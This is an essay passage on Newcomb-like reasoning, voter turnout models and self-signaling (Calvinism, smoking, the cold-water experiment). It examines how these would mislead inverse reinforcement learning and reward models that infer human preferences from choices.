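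Naito and Shirado estimated q at 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device. The difference is in the direction they expected, but the model gives only an 83% probability that q was higher with the AI. The random condition could not have revealed much about q, because participants in it put the device's accuracy at about 50%, and both parts of the formula give the same probability when p is 0.5.

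The mixture model fits the choices slightly better than purely evidential reasoning and clearly better than purely causal reasoning, with scores of 713, 716 and 729 (lower is better). But a model that ignores reasoning, and assigns one fixed rate of one-boxing to everyone with the AI and another to everyone with the random device, would score about 670, calculated from the published rates. The mixture model therefore misses much of the effect it is meant to explain. This must be partly because it relies on reported accuracy, which barely distinguished one-boxers from two-boxers. Naito and Shirado also did not measure internal coherence directly. They inferred q from the choices, so q may also reflect anything else that made people one-box.

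### Evidence that people treat choices as interventions

Other psychologists have found that people often reason causally about what they do. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) propose in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that people think of a choice as an intervention, written do(a). If someone moves a barometer's needle by hand, for example, the reading is not evidence about the weather. People who think of one-boxing this way should not treat it as evidence about what the box contains, so they should take both boxes.

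*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support the proposal. In two of them, participants chose according to the causal structure of a situation rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers told some participants that A and a desired result go together because A causes the result, and told others that they go together because a hidden third factor causes both. People wanted to bring about A in the first case and were comparatively indifferent in the second. If they had valued acts as evidence, they would have wanted A in both.

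Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested the theory in a situation where one cause produced several effects. Participants estimated the probability of an event after someone deliberately chose an act, after an intervention, and after an observation alone. Their estimates for choices resembled those for interventions.

In *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, Nichols and Danks (2007) note that most such experiments tell participants what causes what. In their own experiment, 48 students watched a series of cases and then earned money by picking a fertilizer to make a flower bloom. When only one of the two fertilizers worked, 45 of them picked it. This shows that people can learn causes from examples and act on them, but not that they prefer causal to evidential reasoning. The useless fertilizer was also uncorrelated with blooming, so an evidential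 reasoner would have made the same choice.

These findings conflict less with the Newcomb results than they seem to. Even with an AI predictor, more than half of Naito and Shirado's participants took both boxes. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss limits to causal decision making, including self-deception, which a well-known experiment studied by having people hold an arm in cold water. People may also find it unusually hard to think of their choice in Newcomb's problem as an intervention, because it is harder to imagine escaping a predictor whose purpose is to forecast decisions than overriding a hidden factor that merely inclines people toward an act. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits an observation by the philosopher Dilip Ninan. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports his observation that the appeal of one-boxing disappears in medical versions of the problem,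 where a hidden condition replaces the predictor.

Ninan has another explanation of one-boxing that needs no evidential reasoning. A person may give some small probability to the choice affecting the contents of the box. If that probability is c, and the choice would then fully determine the contents, even causal reasoning favors one-boxing when c is greater than the sure sum divided by the prize. With a sure $1,000 and a $1,000,000 prize, a probability just over 0.001 is enough, so slight doubt could explain one-boxing in the traditional version. With a sure $1 and a $3 prize, c must exceed 1/3. That is a lot of doubt for people who have just read that nothing can change the contents, though some may have it without noticing.

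### What one choice tells a learner

An IRL program that observes one person in Study 2 take only Box B after hearing about the AI can't infer that the AI mattered. If the AI framing turned no would-be one-boxers into two-boxers, about a third of the people who one-boxed under it would also have done so with a random device. In Study 1 the share is nearly two-thirds. Where the AI did matter, the person may have reasoned evidentially, tried to outwit the AI, or believed that the choice could still affect the box. A learner that assumes causal reasoning would first infer that the person dislikes money, which is among the least likely explanations. Naito and Shirado report that participants rarely explained their choices by a preference for one option over the other.

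A learner that assumes causal, Boltzmann-rational choice must attribute the different one-boxing rates to how much people value a dollar, because it treats the payoffs as the same in both conditions. It infers a value of 1.71 from the 15.3% rate with the random device and 0.26 from the rate of about 43.5% with the AI, which would mean that people who hear about an AI care six or seven times less about money. But Naito and Shirado assigned people to the conditions at random, so the groups should have valued money equally. A learner can tell from comparing such groups that its behavioral model is wrong, but not which model is right.

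More observations of the same person could rule out some explanations. Someone who one-boxes when an AI fills the box but takes both boxes when a coin toss determines its contents is probably responding to the prediction. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded mouse movements to study how people arrive at their choice, which the choice alone doesn't show. But more choices between these boxes wouldn't distinguish an evidential reasoner from a causal reasoner who falsely believes that the act can control the contents. Thinking that it does so with probability c leads to the same preference as evidential reasoning about a predictor with accuracy (1 + c)/2. A learner would have to ask people whether they think their choice can change what is in the box, and quasi-magical thinkers, by definition,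 would answer that it can't.

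## Voting as evidence of how others will vote

A large election resembles Newcomb's problem, with millions of like-minded people in place of the predictor. One vote almost never decides the result, but people with similar politics and similar reasons for going to the polls tend to make similar decisions, so a person's own vote is some evidence that others like them will vote too. In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky calls voting a Newcomblike problem for this reason. Most adults in a democracy face this decision, unlike the choice between taking one box and taking both.

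The standard economic model of turnout began with Anthony Downs in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook developed it in 1968. A person votes if

p · B + D > C

where p is the chance that their vote decides the result, B is what they gain if their candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is whatever satisfaction they get from the act itself, such as a sense of duty. In a large electorate p is so small that the expected benefit rarely outweighs the cost, as *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) points out. Without D, only people for whom voting costs almost nothing should turn out. Yet by the same paper's figures, turnout in US presidential elections stayed between about 52% and 62% for some 90 years.

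### What a learner makes of a $10 vote

Suppose that voting takes $10 worth of a person's time and has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. An IRL program that assumes causal reasoning and perfect choice observes this person voting. If the program leaves out D, the value of voting for its own sake, it must infer that B, the benefit of the preferred result, is at least $100 million. If it includes D, it can infer a taste for voting worth about $10. Combinations also fit, such as a B of $50 million and a D of $5. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice doesn't help much. The program could then treat some votes as mistakes, but the formula never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half, so mistakes alone can't explain why more than half of the electorate votes.

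Both inferences can lead to bad decisions. A system that used the $100 million figure would spend $900 of the person's money on a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result. If it instead inferred a taste for voting, it would send the person to the polls even if their candidate were unopposed.

Now suppose that the person reasons evidentially and gets no satisfaction from voting itself. Fifty million people support the same candidate, and the person expects turnout among these supporters to be 0.1 percentage points higher if they themselves vote than if they don't. Their vote is then evidence of 50,000 others. If 50,000 is small compared with the range of plausible margins, that many extra votes are about 50,000 times as likely as one vote to change the result, so the chance is 1 in 200. The person should vote if the result is worth more than $2,000 to them.

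| Other votes that one's own vote is evidence of | Smallest value of the result that justifies a $10 vote |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| 5,000 | $20,000 |
| 50,000 | $2,000 |
| 500,000 | $200 |

These are net votes, so if the person's decision is equally good evidence that the other side's supporters will turn out, the two effects cancel and the figure returns to $100 million.

A belief in a 0.1-point difference isn't obviously unreasonable. Let m be the turnout that a person expects among fellow supporters, and let s be the standard deviation of their uncertainty about it, counting only the part that the other side's turnout doesn't share. If the person regards their own decision as a random draw from this group, then voting instead of abstaining raises the turnout they should expect by

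s² / (m(1 − m))

This follows from Bayes' rule and isn't taken from the literature on turnout. If m is 60% and s is 3 percentage points, the difference is 0.375 points, or 187,500 votes, and the result has to be worth only about $530. If s is 1 point, the result has to be worth $4,800.

Yudkowsky expects evidential reasoning to give much less weight to a vote than this. By election day people have seen how many others like them voted in earlier elections, and may have heard friends say they have voted. He compares this to looking inside the opaque box before choosing. Such knowledge quickly matters because the difference in the formula falls with the square of s. Someone who could predict their side's turnout to within a tenth of a point would again need to value the result at nearly $480,000.

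Treating one's own decision as a random draw also poses a problem. Robert Grafstein, a political scientist, proposed an evidential theory of turnout in 1991. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, part of an archive of graduate students' notes on political science, recounts an analogy from it. To intercept a colleague with similar tastes on the way to work, you ask yourself which route you would take. The objection in the notes is that this works only while you follow your own preference. If you deliberately took the other route, you'd have no reason to expect your colleague to switch. Likewise, someone's inclination to stay home is already evidence that similar people will stay home, and overriding it tells them little more. Grafstein's reply, as quoted there, is that a rational agent can't expect to act out of character. But many people are unsure whether they will bother to vote, and their decision could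 still give them new evidence about what similar people will do.

Votes do cause other votes, as a defender of causal reasoning could point out, but too few to substitute for 50,000 correlated votes. *Social networks and voter turnout* describes an experiment in which canvassers urged one member of a two-voter household to vote, and 60% of the resulting increase in the propensity to vote passed to the other member. If each vote causes another 0.6 votes, the value that a causal learner must infer falls from $100 million to $62.5 million. Even if the effect kept spreading from person to person at the same rate, the total would be only 2.5 votes, and the inferred value would be $40 million.

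### The experiment on the voter's illusion

The second experiment in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) was designed to test whether people respond to this kind of evidence. Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined supporting Party A in a country with 4 million supporters of each of two parties and 4 million independents. Under one theory, supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, and the independents would decide the election. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

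Quattrone and Tversky designed the theories so that a single vote had the same causal impact under both but different value as evidence. A student's decision to vote is no evidence of who will win if the parties' supporters turn out at equal rates, but it is some evidence that Party A will win if the parties' turnout decides the election. More students said they would vote under the second theory, as Quattrone and Tversky had predicted. According to Wikisum, these students were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A.

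That last answer complicates the interpretation, because students who thought their decision influenced others had a false causal belief, and a causal reasoner with that belief would vote too. An evidential reasoner votes because the decision is good news about others, without supposing that it influences them. According to Wikisum's summary of their 1988 article, Quattrone and Tversky describe the illusion as a causal belief that people form when they see that attitudes and turnout go together and presume a causal link. As with one-boxers, only the false belief needs correcting.

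The result also fits a third motive: a student might follow the rule they would want their whole side to follow. If every supporter of Party A followed the rule "vote," the party would win under the theory in which the parties' turnout decides the election. Under the other theory, the rule would make no difference, because the two parties' turnouts are equal anyway. A student with this motive should therefore respond to the two theories just as an evidential reasoner does.

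Acevedo and Krueger (2004) ran two studies that separate the voter's illusion from belief in personal relevance. The latter is the feeling that one's own ballot matters whatever others do, and it could also lead people to vote. In the model above, the illusion inflates the number of votes that come with one's own, while belief in personal relevance inflates p. Someone who puts p at 1 in 10,000 needs to value the result at only $100,000 for voting to be worthwhile, even by causal reasoning. An interviewer can distinguish the two beliefs by asking how likely a person's candidate is to win if the person votes and if they abstain, then asking again with everyone else's decision held fixed. If the person has only the voter's illusion, the two answers should be nearly the same the second time.

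Research on other choices makes it more plausible that people have this illusion. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* studies a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone. People who were more willing to volunteer also expected the other person to be more willing, especially if that person was close to them. Strategic reasoning would produce the opposite pattern, since there is less need to volunteer if somebody else will. People also project their political preferences onto nonvoters. In *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us*, voters predicted that their party would get a larger share if nonvoters voted as well, and the most committed overestimated its support the most. Someone who expects this could treat their own vote as good news even if it were evidence only of higher turnout in general. But neither finding shows that people vote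 because they project their own choices or preferences onto others.

### Other reasons to vote

Concern for other people can justify a vote by purely causal reasoning. *Yes, it can be rational to vote in presidential elections* gives the example of a candidate who would improve life for the average American by the equivalent of $50. For 300 million people that comes to $15 billion (the post gives $1.5 billion, apparently a slip), and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $1,500. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan show that such social preferences can make voting rational even in large elections, because the chance of being decisive shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people affected grows too. Their theory also explains why turnout settles at a level such as 50%, since each vote is more likely to matter when fewer people vote. If a vote costs $10 to cast, a learner that adopted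 this explanation would infer at those odds that the result is worth at least $100 million to everyone together, or about 33 cents per American, if the voter cares about strangers as much as about themselves.

Duty and self-expression are versions of D. *Psychological Dimensions in Voter Choice* (2015) defends an expressive account, in which people want to express their views on matters they barely control. Material self-interest counts for more in markets, where an individual's choice has consequences. If this is right, a learner can misread the choice of candidate as well as the decision to vote. Someone who votes for a party that would raise their taxes may be sincerely expressing a view, but might hesitate if their ballot alone decided the outcome.

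Kantian and rule-utilitarian voters follow the rule that they would want everyone, or everyone on their side, to follow. Unlike a selfish evidential reasoner, a rule-utilitarian counts the whole group's costs as well as its gains. If a rule brings out 50,000 people at $10 each, they spend $500,000 for a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result, so the result has to be worth $100 million in total, or $2 to each of 50 million supporters. The causal altruist needs the same total, because costs and chances both grow in proportion to the number of voters. An observer therefore can't tell from a single vote whether someone is an altruist or a rule-follower. Under logical decision theory, which Yudkowsky prefers, a voter similarly treats the decision as settling what everyone who reasons the same way will do, and weighs the costs to all of them.

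| Explanation | What a $10 vote implies | If the race gets closer | If the person learns how many fellow supporters voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for everyone affected | The result is worth over $100 million in total | More likely to vote | No change, if the race looks equally close |
| Duty or expression | Voting itself is worth over $10 | No change | No change |
| Following a rule for one's side | The result is worth over $100 million in total | More likely to vote | No change, if the race looks equally close |
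| Evidential reasoning | The result is worth over $2,000 to the voter | More likely to vote | Less likely to vote |

The table uses the numbers from the example and assumes that 50,000 votes are correlated with the evidential reasoner's. The predictions are simplified. For instance, a strict Kantian might vote no matter how one-sided the race is.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most researchers have looked at how close the election is. Gerber and colleagues showed people polls during the 2010 US elections for governor, some indicating a close race and some not. People overestimated the chance of a very close result, and they revised their beliefs when they saw the polls. But these beliefs did not affect whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between poll information and turnout. These results make both the evidential and causal explanations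 harder to support, because even 50,000 correlated votes are unlikely to change the result of a landslide. Explanations based on duty and expression fit the results best.

Other evidence suggests that people consider their chance of affecting the result when deciding whether to vote. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* cites a link between narrow margins and high turnout, and laboratory elections in which people abstained more when margins were wide or electorates large. Real elections can produce that link without any voter calculating a probability, since campaigns and friends push people harder to vote in a close race. But the wish to express a preference doesn't explain every vote. *'Rational' Theories of Voter Turnout* (2006) notes that some people vote strategically for a candidate who isn't their favorite, which makes sense only if they have the result in mind. *Asymmetric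 Partisan Voter Turnout Games* (2020) finds that misperceptions of how support divides between the candidates might explain some voting that looks irrational, although its model underestimates turnout in large electorates.

The last column of the table suggests a sharper test for evidential reasoning. Shortly before the polls close, researchers could tell some people exactly how many of their side's supporters have voted, while leaving the other side's total uncertain so that the race looks equally close. Evidential reasoners would lose their reason to vote, just as players in the prisoner's dilemma lose their evidential reason to cooperate once they learn the other player's move. Altruists, dutiful voters and rule-followers would still have a reason to vote. People who vote because they believe their vote causes others to vote would also lose their reason, so researchers would still need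 to ask about that belief. Researchers could also use statistical models that estimate Kantian motives from choices in games.

The evidence that the voter's illusion affects real turnout is still weak. The 1984 voting experiment appears to have no published direct replication, and it measured what students said they would do in an imaginary country. What people say about voting can be a poor guide to whether they vote. In a Facebook experiment with 61 million people, also described in *Social networks and voter turnout*, a message showing friends who had voted made people 2.08% more likely to report voting than a purely informational message did, but public records for a smaller sample showed an increase of only 0.39% in actual voting.

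## Self-signaling and the Calvinist's problem

Calvinists held that God had chosen who would be saved before anyone was born, and that nothing a person did could change that choice. This doctrine gives someone who values acts only for their effects no reason to work hard or live strictly. Yet Calvin's Geneva regulated even dress and haircuts, as Prelec (2011) notes in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*. Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber’s Newcomb problem*, observes that the believer's situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. God is the predictor, salvation is the $1,000,000, and an easy life is the sure $1,000. According to the dominance argument, the saved and the damned should both choose the easy life.

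The sociologist Max Weber explained why believers didn't draw this conclusion in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Good works couldn't earn salvation, but believers came to see them as an indispensable sign of it, and so as a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation." Calvin taught that the saved and the damned look alike from outside, and he rejected attempts to infer God's choice from people's conduct. Most of his followers couldn't bear that uncertainty. Their pastors told them to treat doubt as a temptation of the devil and to work hard at a worldly occupation until they felt confident.

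Weber also used this to explain why Calvinists were so strict. A Calvinist couldn't make up for a lapse with penance and good deeds, as a Catholic could, because the lapse was evidence about a permanent condition and later good deeds didn't cancel it. Only a lifetime of consistent conduct was sufficient evidence, and some believers kept written tables of their sins and progress.

Prelec thinks the same mechanism works without the theology. Anyone who is unsure of something important about themselves can treat their own acts as signs of it, and can choose an act because it would be a good sign.

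### The terms of the model

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec introduced a formal model of self-signaling in 1995 and applied it to temptation in *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003). In the model, a person cares about a trait θ, such as generosity or willpower, but can't observe it directly. The trait's actual value is θ°.

Outcome utility, u(x, θ), is what an outcome x is worth to someone with trait θ who had no choice about it. Prelec and Bodner give the example of a tax that goes to charity. Other things being equal, a generous person feels better about paying it than a selfish person does, but neither learns anything about their own generosity, because both have to pay.

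The self-image, p(θ), is the set of probabilities that the person gives to the possible values of the trait. A second function, V(θ), measures how good or bad the person would feel on finding out the true value for certain. Choosing x freely changes the self-image from p(θ) to p(θ | x), and the resulting change in the average of V is the diagnostic utility of x. The person picks the act with the highest total:

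Total utility of x = u(x, θ°) + λ · Σ V(θ) · [p(θ | x) − p(θ)]

The weight λ sets how much the news counts. At λ = 0, only outcome utility matters, and the person chooses as standard economic theory assumes. Observed choices can reveal at most the product of λ and V, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the choices unchanged.

The formula contains both θ° and p(θ) because the trait influences the choice even though the person can't find it by introspection. Cold tolerance, for example, determines when someone pulls a hand out of icy water, but few people could predict the moment by imagining the experience. The model depends on the trait being hidden in this way, because a person who could tell exactly how tempted they were would learn nothing about the trait from the act. It therefore suits traits that show only in action better than cravings that people can gauge beforehand.

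The diagnostic term closely resembles an evidential expected value, because both weight states by their probability given the act. But an evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem wants the money to be in the box, while the self-signaler in this model enjoys believing that the trait is good. A Calvinist who wanted only to be saved would gain nothing from a false assurance, but one who wanted relief from fear would gain as much from it as from a true one, if it was convincing.

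### Two ways to interpret one's own conduct

The model also needs a rule for what people conclude from their own acts, and Prelec and Bodner consider two. Under the face-value rule, the person assumes they chose x because its outcome utility was highest, and keeps only the values of θ for which that is true. Under the true rule, which later papers call rational, the person knows that the wish for good news also affects their choices, so they keep only the values of θ for which x has the highest total utility.

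Suppose someone gives 25 cents to charity. Taken at face value, the gift shows some concern for the poor. If this interpretation made donors feel generous, the feeling alone would be worth a quarter, and people with no concern for the poor would give one too. The gift therefore can't be evidence of altruism under the true rule, which takes this motive into account. Applying the true rule is circular, because what an act reveals depends on who would choose it, which in turn depends on what it reveals. A solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

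People who discount for their own motives still signal, because discounting weakens good news much more than bad news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, illustrate this with a doctoral student who has made no progress for years. If she says she'll finish her dissertation on schedule, she may not believe herself, since she would like to think so in any case, but she has no such reason to doubt herself if she says she won't. So she keeps saying she'll finish, which reassures her little, to avoid saying she won't.

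An IRL program that assumes a person chooses perfectly for the sake of effects applies the face-value rule to someone else's acts. This parallel isn't in the papers, but it follows from the definitions. A self-signaler who takes their own acts at face value therefore makes the same mistake as the program, so asking them why they acted would tend to confirm the program's error.

### One cigarette

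Prelec's main example adapts a story by John Monterosso and George Ainslie about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her she'll smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette is pointless. If the angel tells her she'll never smoke again after today, the cigarette is harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while she doesn't know whether she'll keep smoking. Monterosso and Ainslie conclude that the choice matters as a precedent for later ones, whereas Prelec treats it as a sign of something already settled.

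In Prelec's version the angel has spoken, but the smoker has no conscious access to the message. She is a quitter if the message was that she will never smoke again, and a lifer if it was that she will smoke forever. The cigarette is worth 1 to a quitter and 3 to a lifer, perhaps because the same chronic appetite causes both the present craving and the future smoking. Learning that she is a quitter is worth 2, learning that she is a lifer is worth 0, and λ is 1.

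Suppose she takes abstaining as proof that she's a quitter and smoking as proof that she's a lifer. Leaving out the value of her earlier self-image, which is the same for both acts, the totals are

| | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Quitter | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Lifer | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The quitter abstains and the lifer smokes, so the interpretations were correct. The quitter wants the cigarette and would enjoy it if it brought no bad news, but a learner that accounts only for outcome utility will infer that she doesn't want it.

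If people make Boltzmann-rational choices by total utility with β = 1, the news keeps its full value, and the learner assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with the same β, then the learner underestimates the cigarette's value by 2, which is the value of the good news. After watching many quitters, it infers −1 instead of 1. For lifers, it infers 1 instead of 3. It gets the difference between the two groups right but the sign wrong for quitters.

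A learner that can also attribute abstaining to a concern for health will make a different mistake, which is to overstate the stakes. A pack a day for 40 years comes to 292,000 cigarettes. If the harm is proportional to the number smoked, a person who gives up 1 unit of pleasure to avoid the harm of one cigarette must put the harm of all of them at 292,000 units or more. The smoker in the example would give up only 2 units to learn that she'll avoid all of that harm. As with the $10 vote, the learner goes wrong because it assumes that the person weighed only the effects of one small act. Prelec and Bodner emphasize that the diagnostic value of an act needn't depend on its size. Someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking shows that he is a thief just as clearly as if he had taken all the money.

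If the smoker starts out 75% sure that she's a quitter, there is a second equilibrium in which both types smoke. She then learns nothing about herself from smoking, so she keeps a self-image worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. For a quitter, smoking is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while abstaining is worth only 2, even if it would prove that she's a quitter. Prelec doesn't discuss this equilibrium, but it satisfies the model's conditions whenever her initial confidence is at least 50%. Two people with identical desires can therefore act differently because they would draw different conclusions about themselves from smoking.

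The face-value rule doesn't work with Prelec's numbers, because neither type would abstain for outcome utility alone. Suppose instead that smoking also causes a cough with a utility of −2, so that the cigarette is worth −1 to a quitter and 1 to a lifer, and that good news is worth 3. A lifer who takes her acts at face value will abstain and wrongly become certain that she'll never smoke again. If she uses the true rule with even prior odds, she'll also abstain, but she'll still think there's a 50% chance that she's a lifer. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell which rule she uses.

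To apply the true rule, a learner would need to know u, V and the self-image. Prelec suggests how an analyst might obtain them for a nation or company that signals to itself. The analyst would ask a decision maker which options would fit the group best if it had a particular trait, then repeat the question for every other trait. Choices between lotteries over traits would supply V and the self-image, and the analyst would then calculate the equilibrium. Prelec advises against asking directly what an act would reveal, because someone inclined to choose the act might interpret it too favorably. But the method still depends on stated values, which Prelec acknowledges amount to the group's official ideology.

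### When both types abstain

As the good news becomes more valuable, abstaining becomes more attractive, and eventually lifers begin to abstain too. If the prior odds are even and both types always abstain, abstaining leaves the probability of being a quitter at 50%. Abstaining is then worth 0.5 × G, where G is the value of the good news. Smoking is worth 3 to a lifer, assuming it would prove that she is one. Lifers therefore always abstain once G reaches 6, although at exactly 6 they are indifferent. A quitter gives up only 1 by abstaining, so she abstains too.

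When G is between 3 and 6, lifers sometimes abstain. If all of them did, abstaining would not be good enough news to justify the sacrifice, but if none of them did, the news would be good enough that they would prefer to abstain. In equilibrium they abstain with probability G/3 − 1, which makes the two options equally attractive to them. The table extends Prelec's example to these cases.

| Value of good news | Quitters | Lifers | Chance that an abstainer is a quitter |
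|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Abstain | Smoke | 100% |
| 4.5 | Abstain | Abstain half the time | 67% |
| Above 6 | Abstain | Abstain | 50% |

In the last row, quitters and lifers both always abstain, so even a learner that has the whole model can't tell them apart, however many times it observes this choice. The cigarette might be worth 1, 3 or any other amount below half the value of the good news. A learner that assumes people reason causally will become increasingly confident that everyone dislikes cigarettes.

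The threshold depends on the smoker's initial self-image. If the smoker starts with probability p of being a quitter, lifers always abstain when p × G is at least 3. The good news therefore has to be worth at least 3.33 at p = 0.9 and at least 30 at p = 0.1. In this model, a good opinion of oneself helps maintain a rule because there is more to lose by breaking it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec derive a similar threshold for someone who has made a guess and must then judge whether it was right. At even odds, the person will always confirm the guess if λ is more than 2c/a, where a is the reward for guessing right and c is the reward for judging correctly afterward.

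Economists call an equilibrium in which all types act alike a pooling equilibrium. Prelec interprets it as a personal rule that people follow regardless of their private preferences. Following the rule doesn't change their self-image, but breaking it causes a severe loss. This matches the traditional Calvinist view that virtue doesn't guarantee salvation but a dissolute life proves damnation. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where washing doesn't convince the person that their hands are clean, but failing to wash would convince them that their hands are dirty.

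They use a character called Tom, who is deciding whether to have casual sex, to show how such rules become stricter. His temptation is the sum of a lasting inclination and the attraction of the moment. Each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and he can't tell them apart. Tom hopes his inclination is low. If he gives in whenever temptation exceeds 0.5, which is most of the time, abstaining lowers his estimate of his inclination from 0.5 to about 0.17, and giving in raises it only to 0.55. If he gives in only when temptation exceeds 1.5, abstaining lowers the estimate only to 0.45, while giving in raises it to 0.83. The better he expects himself to behave, the less abstaining lowers his estimate and the more giving in raises it.

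Under the true rule, the effort can't improve a person's self-image on average. When quitters abstain and lifers smoke, the quitters' good news exactly offsets the lifers' bad news, and when both abstain, neither gets any news. But refusing the cigarettes is a real loss. Whether a system acting for such a person should help satisfy the wish for good news is a separate question about which motives count as preferences.

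The balance also changes when people choose in advance or hypothetically. Prelec and Bodner consider a binding resolution that takes effect only if the temptation arises. The chance that it won't arise reduces the outcome utility at stake but not the diagnostic utility, which the person receives on making the resolution. In the earlier example of the smoker with even odds and good news worth 2, if she has only a 10% chance of being offered the cigarette, a lifer who resolves to refuse it gives up 0.3 in expected pleasure to protect a self-image worth 1. Both types resolve to refuse, although the lifer would have smoked if the cigarette had been in front of her.

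Prelec and Bodner don't apply this to reward models. A person who compares two descriptions of conduct to train one usually doesn't have to live with either, so there is little outcome utility to weigh against the pleasure of preferring the admirable one. If the comparison is diagnostic at all, it may reveal even less about what people want than a choice that had consequences for them.

### Forced acts and acts with a good excuse

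Only free choices are informative in this model. Prelec notes that a smoker who takes a cigarette at gunpoint gets no bad news from it. The same holds for someone who smokes for a worthwhile purpose, such as pleasing a host. In the example, if pleasing the host is worth more than 1, smoking is worth more than 2 even to a quitter, which is more than the good news from not smoking can be worth. Both types then smoke, so smoking doesn't reveal which type a person is.

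This causes trouble for IRL, which learns from choices, because the model defines outcome utility by what people would feel if they had no choice. The learner can't infer people's preferences from what they are forced to do. It could instead observe how pleased people are with things they didn't choose, if it could measure that. It could also look for free choices with a good excuse, such as accepting a cigarette to please a host, but then it would have to separate the value of the cigarette from the value of pleasing the host.

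### Other motives for the same strict life

People also behave well to impress others. This motive is hard to separate from self-signaling in Weber's example, because a believer's apparent state of grace determined their admission to Communion, and with it their social standing. Prelec and Bodner accept that an audience would strengthen many of the motives they describe, but argue that some pleasure or pain remains when nobody is watching. The algebra is nearly the same for both motives, with the audience's beliefs in place of the self-image. A learner could separate the two by comparing public with private conduct, if the person believes the private choices are private.

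An act can also change the trait instead of revealing it. If refusing one cigarette strengthens the will to refuse the next, the smoker has an ordinary causal reason to abstain, and IRL can handle this by including willpower in the state and the strengthening in the transition function. Prelec and Bodner rule out this effect by assuming that Tom's inclination is fixed and that exercising self-control doesn't strengthen it. Real choices usually combine these motives. For example, jogging in a heat wave may be evidence of willpower, but it also makes the jogger slightly fitter.

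Self-signalers can want different things. Harry, another of Prelec and Bodner's characters, faces the same temptation as Tom but cares about his inclination only because it predicts how often he'll give in later. Both may abstain today. If they learned that no such opportunity would ever come again, Harry would lose his diagnostic reason to abstain, while Tom would keep his. Prelec and Bodner don't make this comparison, but it follows from the characters' different V functions. A system that removed all future temptations would give Harry what he wants but wouldn't ease Tom's worry about his character.

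*Predestination and the Protestant Ethic* (Alaoui and Sandroni, 2013) offers a different account of the Calvinist, in which he learns whether he is saved from the results of his act, not from the act itself. In its model of Weber's thesis, believers are fully rational and want to know sooner whether they are saved. In the simplest example, a believer begins with a 50% chance of being in a state of grace. If he saves little, his luck in business doesn't depend on whether he is in grace, so he learns nothing from his results. If he saves a lot, he prospers when he is in grace and fails when he isn't. He therefore saves a lot to find out whether he is in grace, accepting that the news may be bad.

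Alaoui and Sandroni's main theorem shows that, under their assumptions, the utility functions of these believers are equivalent to those of secular people who want to be richer than average for its own sake. An observer who sees only how much people work and save therefore can't tell whether they want wealth or signs of grace. The observer could distinguish Alaoui and Sandroni's believer from a self-signaler by asking what each would do if he could never find out in his lifetime how his investments turned out. The believer who saves to learn from the results would lose that reason to save, but the self-signaler would keep saving because he learns from the act itself.

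## Experiments on self-signaling

In the same 1984 paper as their voting experiment, Quattrone and Tversky reported a laboratory version of the Calvinist's problem, with a healthy heart in place of salvation. Each of 38 students held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it. People typically manage 30 to 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The researchers then told the students that there are two types of heart, one of which leads to a shorter and less healthy life, and that exercise changes tolerance to cold differently in the two types. Some students heard that exercise makes people with healthy hearts more tolerant, and the others heard that it makes them less tolerant. Everyone then pedaled an exercise bike for a minute and put the arm back in the water.

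Quattrone and Tversky had invented the heart types. Even students who believed in them had no reason to think that holding an arm in cold water could change the heart they were born with. But most students shifted in the direction that meant good news. The average time rose by about 12 seconds in the first group and fell by about 8 in the second. Numbness, practice and the exercise itself can't explain this difference, because they should have affected both groups the same way.

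An IRL program that assumes people reason causally would conclude that the water had become more pleasant for one group and less pleasant for the other. Suppose that each further second hurts in proportion to the time already spent, and that people stop when the pain outweighs a fixed wish to follow instructions. A student who goes from 35 seconds to 47 then seems to mind the water about a quarter less, and one who drops from 35 to 27 seems to mind it about 30% more. If the program leaves out the wish to follow instructions, it has to infer that everyone likes cold water for a while, and that the group that stayed in longer has come to like it more.

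The program could be partly right, because students who assumed they were healthy, and expected healthy people to feel less pain, may really have felt less. This can't be distinguished from a deliberate effort to get a good result by immersion times alone.

### What the students said afterward

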